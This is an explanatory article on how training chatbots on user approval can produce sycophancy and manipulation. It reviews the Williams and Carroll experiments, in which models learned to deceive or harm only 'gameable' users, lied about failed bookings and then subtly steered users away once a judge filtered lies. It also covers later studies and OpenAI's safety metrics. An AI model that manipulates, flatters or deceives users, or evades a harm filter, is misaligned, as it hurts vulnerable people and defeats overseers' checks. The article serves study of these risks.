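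This works only if the model can tell the groups apart. In follow-up tests where half of the users were gameable, the researchers made the groups harder to distinguish or made them differ in some arbitrary way. A difference in favorite color was enough for the model to learn to give harmful replies to users who liked red and not to those who liked blue. When both groups opened with identical messages, the model had to infer the difference during the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

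Weak clues would probably be less useful if gameable users were rare. Suppose a harmful reply gains four rating points from a gameable user and loses four from anyone else. It raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If half of all users are gameable, any clue that a user is one of them is enough. If 2% are, the odds without a clue are 1 to 49, so the clue must be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. A note that someone believes the chatbot is infallible could easily be that informative, but a vague first message might not be.

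In the version published at the ICLR machine learning conference, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) worded the 2% result more cautiously than in the preprint. They wrote that training "can" produce this targeting, and specified that the chatbot's memory contained information that distinguished the two groups.

### Why an average would miss it

Suppose a developer scores 10,000 conversations for harm, from 0 to 100, and 200 of them are with gameable users. Before training, those 200 conversations and the other 9,800 both average 5. Afterward, the 200 average 85 and the rest still average 5. The overall average is now (200 × 85 + 9,800 × 5) / 10,000, or 6.6. The developer could easily mistake that 1.6-point rise for a slight change in tone.

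The average could even end up better than before training. If the developer also adds safety training that lowers the majority's score from 5 to 3, the average becomes 4.64, although the 200 gameable users are no better off.

| | Gameable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After training on approval | 85 | 5 | 6.6 |
| With added safety training | 85 | 3 | 4.64 |

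Reading a sample of conversations helps only if the sample is large enough. A reviewer who reads 100 at random will see two gameable users on average, and has about a 13% chance of seeing none. A fixed set of test questions with no information about the user may contain nothing that triggers the behavior, however many questions it has. Breaking the scores down by type of user would expose the problem, but the developer would first have to know which types to compare, and the favorite-color result shows that the dividing line need not be obvious.

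### Mixing in safety data

The researchers tried to prevent the harm while still training on approval. One approach was to add examples from two public collections of human judgments of safe and helpful replies, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's SafeRLHF. They split each comparison into a positive and a negative example and included both in every round of KTO. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, harmful behavior decreased only slightly in some settings, and hardly at all in therapy talk.

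The safety data did improve the model's results on standard tests. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The "answers" test measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions shifts when the user hints at an answer. In the "feedback" test, the model comments on a poem, argument or math solution, and the score measures how much its praise depends on whether the user claims to like the work or to have written it. The toxicity score is the share of unfinished sentences that the model completed with toxic text at least once in 25 tries. Lower scores are better on all three tests.

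| Model | Sycophancy: answers | Sycophancy: feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with HH-RLHF data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

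Williams and colleagues conclude that user-feedback training often had no effect on these benchmarks, though two cases fit this less well. Training on therapy talk with only gameable users raised two of the three scores by half, and training on political questions raised the "answers" score by almost two-thirds. A developer comparing each model with its predecessor might have investigated those increases. But the model that lied about bookings had the same scores as the original, and the one that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better. The therapy model trained with safety data scored better than the original on all three tests but was still harmful to its users.

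The harm spread beyond the situations used for training. The model trained on action advice also lied consistently about bookings, which it had not been trained on. In the comments on the blog post, a member of the team guessed that the benchmark scores would be much worse if the test prompts included the gameable users' character traits. Testers would still need to know which traits to include.

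### Filtering the ratings with a model judge

The other approach used GPT-4o-mini to read the conversations and keep harmful ones out of the thumbs-up examples. The team tried a general instruction to identify harm, a longer list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff of 2, about the level of the untrained model's replies in therapy conversations. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was clearly best, and using versions together didn't add up their benefits.

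The judge failed in two ways. In therapy talk and political questions, it recognized most of the harmful conversations, but the model kept producing them. Late in the therapy training, the judge was rejecting nearly all conversations. The paper's explanation is that mildly bad replies passed the filter and earned higher ratings than good ones. Training on that difference pushed the model further in the same direction, to replies worse than any it had been rewarded for. If this is right, removing every harmful example from the data isn't enough. The developer would also have to make sure that users don't consistently prefer the slightly worse of two acceptable replies.

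In booking assistance and action advice, the judge often did not recognize the harm. The researchers had shown it the failed bookings and told it that hiding errors from the user was deception. The filter stopped the model from claiming false bookings, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking. It told a user who wanted a weekend pass for a film festival that reading subtitles can be tiring and that a shorter film might be a better start. Users eventually discover a false booking, but someone who decides to skip a festival may never suspect that anything went wrong. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiment, Carroll compared this to "whack a mole," because the incentive remains each time the behavior is removed, and the behavior returns in a subtler form.

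Once the judge helped select training examples, it was no longer an independent check, but it still had some value as a filter on finished replies. It could block most of the harmful replies to therapy messages and political questions, though it would have let through many of the subtler ones about bookings and advice.

The model's own explanations were also an unreliable check. When the researchers asked it to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering, it occasionally described exploiting a user's weaknesses. More often it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one test, the researchers wrote in the prompt that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user painfully, and the model concluded that the doctors were wrong.

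### How realistic the experiment was

No real person rated any of these conversations. The researchers wrote the instructions that made gameable users reward validation, so it is not surprising that the model learned to validate them. The experiment tested whether ordinary training on such ratings would override a model's safety training, and whether the model would single out the users who gave them. The models were small, even for 2024, and simulated approval was the main or only reward, whereas OpenAI combined user ratings with rewards for correctness and safety. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing language models for users' well-being, takes OpenAI's rollback as evidence that this kind of sycophancy is not an edge case, but the rollback cannot confirm the more extreme behavior in the experiment.

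Williams and colleagues concede that some details are unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails and harmful actions that lead to better ratings. They say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not estimate how often it does. For that purpose, it would be enough if a small fraction of real users gave such ratings, and they offer several reasons to expect that some would. Some people like to have their views confirmed, or rate a reply before its consequences appear. Others cannot see what the chatbot did, and a few may reward harmful replies on purpose. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, who found with real people that training on evaluators' approval can make a model better at convincing them that wrong answers are right.

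This reply is persuasive for booking assistance, where users are vulnerable only in that they cannot see an error message, but it is less complete for therapy talk. Whether a deployed model would learn to target 2% of its users depends on how many of those users leave ratings and how clearly their conversations identify them. Experiments with simulated users cannot settle either point, though records of what real users approve of can at least show whether such ratings exist. The authors note that a trial that deliberately trained a chatbot this way on vulnerable people would be hard to justify.

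### Later experiments

Two studies from October 2025 extended the work but did not replicate it exactly. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also simulated people seeking therapy, and varied the share of "biased" users who rewarded unhealthy advice. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the conversations that users rated best and worst, then tested it for deception in unrelated situations. The model was deceptive in 27.9% of test cases when there were no biased users. With 10% biased users, the rate was 31.1% under KTO and 30.5% under a method that used only the best-rated conversations.

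Hu and colleagues' general test detected a change, unlike most of the tests that Williams and colleagues ran, but the tests measured different things and the change was small. The deception rate also didn't rise steadily. It fell under both methods when the share of biased users rose from 10% to 20%. With only biased users, it reached 32.2% under KTO and 36.5% under the other method. Hu and colleagues measured overall dishonesty, so their results don't show whether the model treated biased users differently from other users.

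*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested persuasion rather than therapy. El and Zou had two small models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and trained each model on whichever version a simulated audience of 20 preferred. Approval and misconduct mostly rose together. Posts by one model, Qwen, contained disinformation 1.7% of the time before training and 4.8% afterward, under the training method that won it the most approval. One exception was the other model, Llama, whose posts also became more popular but whose disinformation rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Because the majority's choice determined the reward, the models had little to gain from catering to a small minority.

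El and Zou also checked one result with real people. Participants compared product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training, and they preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. Training on simulated approval also made the model's writing more appealing to human readers in this case, but it raised the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product from 2.3% to 2.6%.

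## What real users' approval rewards

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) gave early evidence that people's ratings reward sycophancy. In 15,000 comparisons from the HH-RLHF dataset, matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply a rater preferred. No single feature of a reply changed its chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so the effect was modest. Raters also favored truthful replies.

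Those raters were crowdworkers who judged each reply as if they had written the request themselves. Three studies published in 2026 add evidence, two of them from people more like the users whose thumbs-up clicks OpenAI used for GPT-4o.

### Thumbs-up clicks on Claude.ai

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studies how conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, affect people's control over their own beliefs and choices. It defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone really values, so the study mostly measures "disempowerment potential," meaning that a conversation is of a kind that could lead to one of these outcomes. It grades three types of disempowerment potential, each from none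 to severe.

| Type | Moderate | Severe | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude validates a questionable belief | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user regularly asks Claude to rule on right and wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user regularly hands over significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

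The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest. More than 95% of Opus's grades were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a moderate case graded as severe would count as a match.

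Severe reality distortion potential, the most common of the three, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The frequencies for the other two come from Anthropic's summary of the study. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some type, compared with under 1% for software development.

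Sharma and colleagues used a second dataset to find out how users felt about such conversations. It contained about 564,000 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8%. The share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential, for all three types and across topics. Because the baseline was already so high, the difference could not have exceeded about 20 points.

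There are other explanations for at least some of this gap. One is that approval rose over the same period that conversations with disempowerment potential became more common. Monthly approval went from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and these conversations increased especially after May 2025. Even if users had rated them like all others from the same month, their pooled approval could have been up to 4 percentage points above the baseline. Another explanation is that two of the three types depend largely on what the user does. Someone who regularly asks Claude to make their decisions probably thinks well of Claude already, and may click thumbs-up whatever it replies.

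Each rating also covered a whole conversation, and no user saw what a less compliant Claude would have written. The data therefore show more clearly that users don't rate these conversations lower than that they prefer them. The absence of lower ratings is already a problem for a developer who trains on them, because the training would not discourage the compliance.

### Ratings after the user has acted

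The pattern partly reversed when a conversation contained signs that the potential had become real. Some users told Claude they regretted sending a partner or relative a message it had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me." Approval was substantially below the baseline in conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgments.

This drop is partly a result of the method, because the graders looked for regret, among other signs, and people who regret taking Claude's advice are unlikely to approve of it. Still, the drop suggests that ratings collected after users have seen how the advice turned out would contain information that immediate ratings don't.

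Reality distortion was the exception. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average, even though some had acted on the belief by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. People who hold a false belief think it is true, so asking them for the rating later would not necessarily correct the rating.

### A test of a preference model

Developers often train a chatbot on a preference model, which predicts the replies that people will prefer, rather than on raw clicks. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model pick the best from groups of increasing size. The share of disempowering replies among its picks did not change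 substantially as the groups grew, which means the model neither substantially favored nor disfavored them.

In one published example, a user who has a report due and hasn't eaten all day asks the chatbot to "just decide for me." Both replies recommend eating first, then returning to the report. The preference model scored the reply phrased as orders 0.838 and the one that left the decision to the user −0.139. It isn't obvious that the second reply serves a hungry, tired person better, so a preference for the first is weak evidence of harm. The model that graded the replies was also noisy, and sometimes gave different grades to two replies with identical advice only because one added a phrase like "you know best."

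### Experiments on flattering advice

Researchers have to vary flattery deliberately to learn whether people prefer it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments that did this with 2,405 people in the United States. The researchers registered their analysis plans in advance.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a reply that either endorsed their behavior or agreed with the forum users. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The sycophantic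 chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the relationship | Rated quality | Likely to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
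| Imagined dispute, labeled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Compared with the other version, the live chat made people feel about 25% more in the right and about 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. Participants rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and trusted the chatbot more. Many called it "objective" or "fair." Neither the tone nor the label significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, although they rated replies higher when they believed a person had written them.

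These results are better evidence of cause than the Claude.ai ratings, because the only planned difference between the groups was the kind of reply. But the chatbot either endorsed the participant's behavior or disapproved of it, with no neutral version, so some of the effect on ratings may reflect dislike of criticism rather than enjoyment of praise. Cheng and colleagues say that participants often took "neutral" replies as approval anyway. Also, nobody had established who was at fault in the live chat. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case the endorsement was accurate and no apology was called for.

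In the same work, Cheng and colleagues gave 11 chatbots 2,000 posts whose authors the forum had judged in the wrong. The chatbots sided with the author in 51% of cases. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the study's human baselines in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. In their published response, Cheng and colleagues accepted that any single baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outsider. The dispute is about how much more agreeable chatbots are than people, and it doesn't affect the three experiments, which compared two kinds of reply with each other.

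### Separating flattery from deserved agreement

A preference for agreement is harmless, and even useful, when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study from October, therefore counts agreement as sycophantic only when the reply should have corrected, qualified or resisted what the user said. An AI grader first labels each of the user's claims as, for example, valid, invalid, contested or unsupported. It then rates the reply from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). In one check, the grader matched the majority verdict of three human labelers on 92% of 299 replies.

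The team applied this grader to three collections of human choices. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose between replies as if the request were their own. In Chatbot Arena, later renamed LM Arena, members of the public voted on answers to their own questions. Community Alignment, designed to study how people's values differ, contains choices from annotators in five countries. Each margin in the table is how often people preferred the more agreeable reply minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

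| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| **Margin, all claims** | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin, contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
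| Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter. The overall margins in favor of agreement are small, and much of the preference is for agreeing with claims that deserved agreement. In HH-RLHF, for example, the margin is 14.5 points for valid factual claims and only 3.4 for invalid moral ones.

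This conclusion fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment better than Chatbot Arena. In Chatbot Arena, voters favored agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims by a much wider margin than agreement with valid factual claims. The margin also rose with the stakes, from 7.8 points when a wrong claim could do little harm to 16.3 when it could do a lot, whereas in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. Chatbot Arena is the collection most like the feedback a chatbot company gets from its own users, so its results matter most to a developer that trains on such feedback.

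### Who gives the rating

The results of the Meta study and the *Science* experiments are closer than their headlines suggest. The confidence interval for rated quality in the live-chat experiment implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic chatbot would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the other chatbot about 59% of the time. Measured as in the table above, that is a margin of about 18 percentage points, not far from the 23.4 in Chatbot Arena.

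In both cases, people were judging answers to questions they had brought themselves. The margin for invalid moral claims is much smaller among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, who were only playing the user, and it is slightly negative in Community Alignment. One likely explanation is that people enjoy being told they are right but have less reason to care whether a stranger is told the same. This fits an experiment in the 2023 paper, in which crowdworkers compared a persuasive reply confirming someone else's misconception with one explaining the mistake. They usually preferred the correction, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize.

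The comparison is weaker because the three groups rated different replies, written by different models to different questions. Community Alignment's overall margin is small partly because many of its pairs had equally agreeable replies. Leaving those pairs out narrows the difference between the groups, but its annotators still chose the more agreeable reply 52% of the time, compared with 59% in each of the other two collections.

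Using more detached raters also has a drawback. A crowdworker can often see that a reply is flattering, but only the user knows whether it solved their problem, which is a large part of what developers want to learn from a thumbs-up.

### How training enlarges a small preference

A preference of 59% to 41% sounds too weak to do much harm. How much it matters depends on how hard the developer optimizes.

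Preference models commonly turn choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the difference between two replies' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. In Chatbot Arena, the odds in favor of the more agreeable reply were 28.4 to 19.8, so its score would be higher by 0.36. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to maximize the score, usually minus a penalty, with weight β, for drifting from the starting model. At the optimum, the odds that the model gives one reply rather than another are the starting model's odds multiplied by *e*^(score difference/β).

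Suppose the starting model is equally likely to agree with the user or correct them, and nothing else affects the score. With β = 1, the trained model agrees 59% of the time, matching the voters' preference. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is *e*^3.6, or about 37, and the model agrees 97% of the time. At that β, even Community Alignment's odds of 15.8 to 14.3 would produce agreement 73% of the time.

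These figures apply when no other reward opposes the preference. If a correction earned an extra 0.5 for accuracy, it would have the higher total score, and the model with β = 0.1 would agree only about 20% of the time. Strong optimization makes the model heavily favor whichever reply scores slightly higher. That may be why, in the 2023 paper, optimizing replies against the preference model behind Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. It also fits OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, in which the thumbs signal helped tip the balance toward flattery.

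Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed a much milder amplification in an experiment that replaced human raters with an AI judge. They chose 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write two scoring rubrics for each, one rewarding the value and one rewarding its opposite. The instructions to Claude did not mention sycophancy, but its rubric favoring social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

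The team then trained a small Llama model on each rubric with a method called GRPO. For every prompt, GRPO samples a group of replies and reinforces each one according to

(reply's score − group's average score) / group's standard deviation.

Because of the division, a small scoring advantage for agreement can have a large influence when the replies are otherwise nearly tied.

After 10 training steps, models trained to favor the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than models trained on the opposite rubrics. The gap grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, when the rates were 39.88% and 36.93%. A model trained with a neutral judge had a rate of 37.89%, so about two-thirds of the final gap came from the rubrics that promoted the values. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction.

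The researchers had picked values because their rubrics tended to reward agreement, and with 20 randomly chosen values the gaps went in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can have this effect, but not how often developers' rubrics do. It also shows that a company can't avoid the problem just by replacing its users' votes with an AI judge.

### Agreement that comes from the user's profile

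A finished model can also become more agreeable without further training. Many chatbots receive a stored profile of the user along with each question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on about 3,300 questions written for invented users, with and without a one-paragraph user profile directly before the question. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

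A profile of the wrong person made little difference, and a long series of unrelated math and science questions lowered the rate by 1.45 points. The increase therefore came from information about the user, not just from a longer prompt. Long conversations that revealed a user's personality raised the rate by 1.70 to 2.55 points without any profile, even when the conversation belonged to someone else. Placing a long conversation between the correct profile and the question cut the profile's effect by roughly half or more. The invented users expressed their preferences more plainly than real people do, so the effect in ordinary use is probably smaller.

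The 6.97 points measure an increase in how often models behaved badly. The 10.6 points for HH-RLHF describe which replies people chose, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any model on those choices. The 6.97 points therefore do not show that profiles cause more sycophancy than human ratings do. But a developer that tests for sycophancy without user profiles would miss the increase, much as standard benchmarks missed the targeting in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

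## ChatGPT's metrics after the rollback

After withdrawing the April 2025 update, OpenAI kept training ChatGPT on user feedback but said it had limited that feedback's influence. Over the next year and a half, the company began to measure signs of psychological harm far more closely than it had in April. Its executives also pressed staff to win back users who found the safer model cold.

### GPT-5 and the complaints about its tone

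Schechner and colleagues report that in the spring of 2025 OpenAI declared an internal "code orange" over sycophancy, marking the problem as urgent. In August, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model. OpenAI called the new model "less effusively agreeable," and Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that it pushed back against delusional thinking.

Outsiders also found an improvement. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two models in October. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition, but couldn't detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. An MIT lab that had earlier worked with OpenAI found GPT-5 significantly better in simulated mental health crises, though it still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

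Many users disliked GPT-5. They said it was colder, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had planned to withdraw GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, but within days Altman promised to keep the older model for paying subscribers. One user told him on Reddit that the strong bonds people had formed with GPT-4o should count as "a measure of success." Two months later, OpenAI published estimates of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which it treated as a safety concern.

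OpenAI also made GPT-5 itself warmer. According to Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone*, the company added small touches such as "Good question" and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. OpenAI had no such check in April. But it gave no scores to support the claim, and Futurism pointed out that it hadn't explained how praising a user's input differs from sycophancy.

### The October 2025 figures

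On October 3, OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. It published the results on October 27 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work, for example by writing ideal replies or rating the model's replies. The company also expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

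OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.15% have conversations that contain explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. Some people belong to more than one group. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

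These figures don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Platformer notes that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year, so any product this widely used will have many users who are unwell. The figures could also understate the risk. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking, perhaps 5% to 15% of the population, are among those most vulnerable to constant validation.

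OpenAI also estimated that, in live conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, ChatGPT's replies fell short of the company's guidance 65% less often than before. The table compares this reduction with results from automated tests and from clinicians' own ratings. The automated column is calculated from the published pass rates, which rose from 27% to 92% for mental health, from 77% to 91% for self-harm and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance.

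| Reduction in unsatisfactory replies | Automated tests (compared with August GPT-5) | Live conversations (compared with August GPT-5) | Clinicians' ratings (compared with GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | 80% | 42% |

### How OpenAI produces these figures

OpenAI starts with detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe types of sensitive conversation and the replies it does and doesn't want. Outside clinicians review its definitions. An automated system then flags conversations that seem to fit a category, and the company estimates how common they are. It measures the quality of replies by checking them against the same guides.

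Flagging these conversations is difficult because they are rare. Suppose 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 630 people correctly and about 1,000 incorrectly, so the apparent rate is 0.16%, more than double the true one. If engineers then halve the false alarms, the apparent rate drops by about 30% even though no user is better off. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough real cases, and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

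Clinicians grading the replies agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Two clinicians who each labeled 30% of replies undesirable at random would agree 58% of the time, so the observed agreement is only moderately better than chance. A model could therefore satisfy one clinician or an automated grader without satisfying another clinician.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that language models grade the automated tests. A system card is a developer's safety report about a model. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which helps find faults but can exaggerate progress. If two equally good models each fail 20% of cases independently, and testers keep only the cases that the first model failed, the first will score 0% and the second 80%. The August GPT-5 scored 27% on the mental health test,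 so the selection was less extreme, but selection may account for part of the jump to 92%.

### Have the safety scores become targets?

OpenAI says it uses its guides both to teach the model and to track its performance, so the standard behind the published scores is also an optimization target. This is a reasonable way to teach a model what clinicians want, but it means that compliance with the guides is not a held-out measure of whether users are safe.

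A model might learn to satisfy the grader by adding a hotline number and a few calming phrases, or to respond well only when users describe their distress in terms the guides anticipate. Staff under pressure to report a lower prevalence could narrow what the classifier counts. Bad replies could also become subtler, as they did when Williams and colleagues filtered out their chatbot's lies about bookings.

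There is no public evidence that any of this has happened at OpenAI. The automated tests in the table show the largest improvements in the two areas where clinicians saw the smallest, but different baselines could explain some of that gap, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and the automated tests compared it with the August GPT-5. The way OpenAI chose its test cases could also explain some of it. The Stanford and MIT results are evidence against the idea that the improvement exists only in OpenAI's scores, although both concern GPT-5 more generally and neither measures the effect of the October update separately.

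OpenAI would need to know what happened to users afterward to settle the matter, and all of its October figures describe what people typed or how ChatGPT replied. It has studied users' well-being before, working with MIT to survey more than 4,000 users and follow 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often.

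OpenAI subtracts points for length on HealthBench, its test of medical advice, because longer answers tend to score higher. In the professional version of the test, the penalty is 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) shows that this lowered the August 2026 ChatGPT model's score from 56.6 to 54.0. The company describes no similar correction for replies that merely sound caring.

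### Code orange and code red

In October 2025, the month OpenAI published its mental health figures, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared another code orange, this time about growth. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that his message described the greatest competitive pressure the company had ever faced and said the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

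A faster or more reliable chatbot could meet that goal without more flattery. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said the company watches return rates because they show that ChatGPT is useful. But return rates had also been higher for the sycophantic version in April, so meeting the goal wouldn't show whether people were returning for better help or for more validation.

Altman said in mid-October that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues," so ChatGPT could become friendlier again. Customers could choose a personality such as "candid," "quirky" or "friendly." The new safety results thus helped justify relaxing some of the restraint that had made GPT-5 unpopular. Whether that was premature depends on how well those results predict what happens to vulnerable users.

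In early December, after Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's models on LM Arena, Altman went further and declared a "code red." He told staff to pause side projects, including the Sora video generator, for eight weeks and concentrate on ChatGPT. According to Schechner and colleagues, he wrote in his memo that the top priority was to improve the company's models through "better use of user signals," and that the models should top rankings like LM Arena. He also wanted more personalization, which can itself make a chatbot more agreeable.

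One person who had worked on GPT-4o said training on user signals had produced a "wow" increase in daily use. Another said once OpenAI had a model of users' preferences, it could "max out the score." LM Arena rankings depend on the same kind of preference, so a higher ranking would be little evidence of whether the new training had made ChatGPT more sycophantic.

Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* interprets the memo as a decision to boost engagement even if ChatGPT becomes more sycophantic. The quoted passages don't establish this. "Better use" could mean giving feedback more weight or filtering out ratings that reward flattery. Altman reportedly believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of the approach and could now benefit from it.

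In its defense, OpenAI says that balancing user feedback with expert review and testing lets it make ChatGPT warmer without making it overly agreeable. The company already had versions of these checks when it launched the April 2025 update, though it has since added better tests. OpenAI doesn't say in its statement how much weight it now gives user feedback, or what happens when that feedback conflicts with expert review.

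### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that the model was still OpenAI's highest-scoring for sycophancy. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If the percentage refers to the 800 million weekly users, the number is 800,000.

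Some of these users begged Altman to keep GPT-4o, and others tried to train their own copies through OpenAI's developer interface. They objected partly to newer safeguards that discouraged the kind of relationship they had with the model. Their earlier protest had delayed its retirement by six months, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

OpenAI said it considered feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it gave users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Letting people choose a tone is safer than making the chatbot as warm for everyone as its most devoted users want. But the people who choose the warmest setting may include those most likely to become dependent on the chatbot, and an average across all users could hide the effect on them.

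TechRadar's *Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI also reduced what it called "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 Instant, then one of ChatGPT's main models. This phrasing seemed designed to prolong conversations. Training on engagement could produce such a habit, but OpenAI didn't say what caused it.

### Sycophancy and mental health tests in 2026

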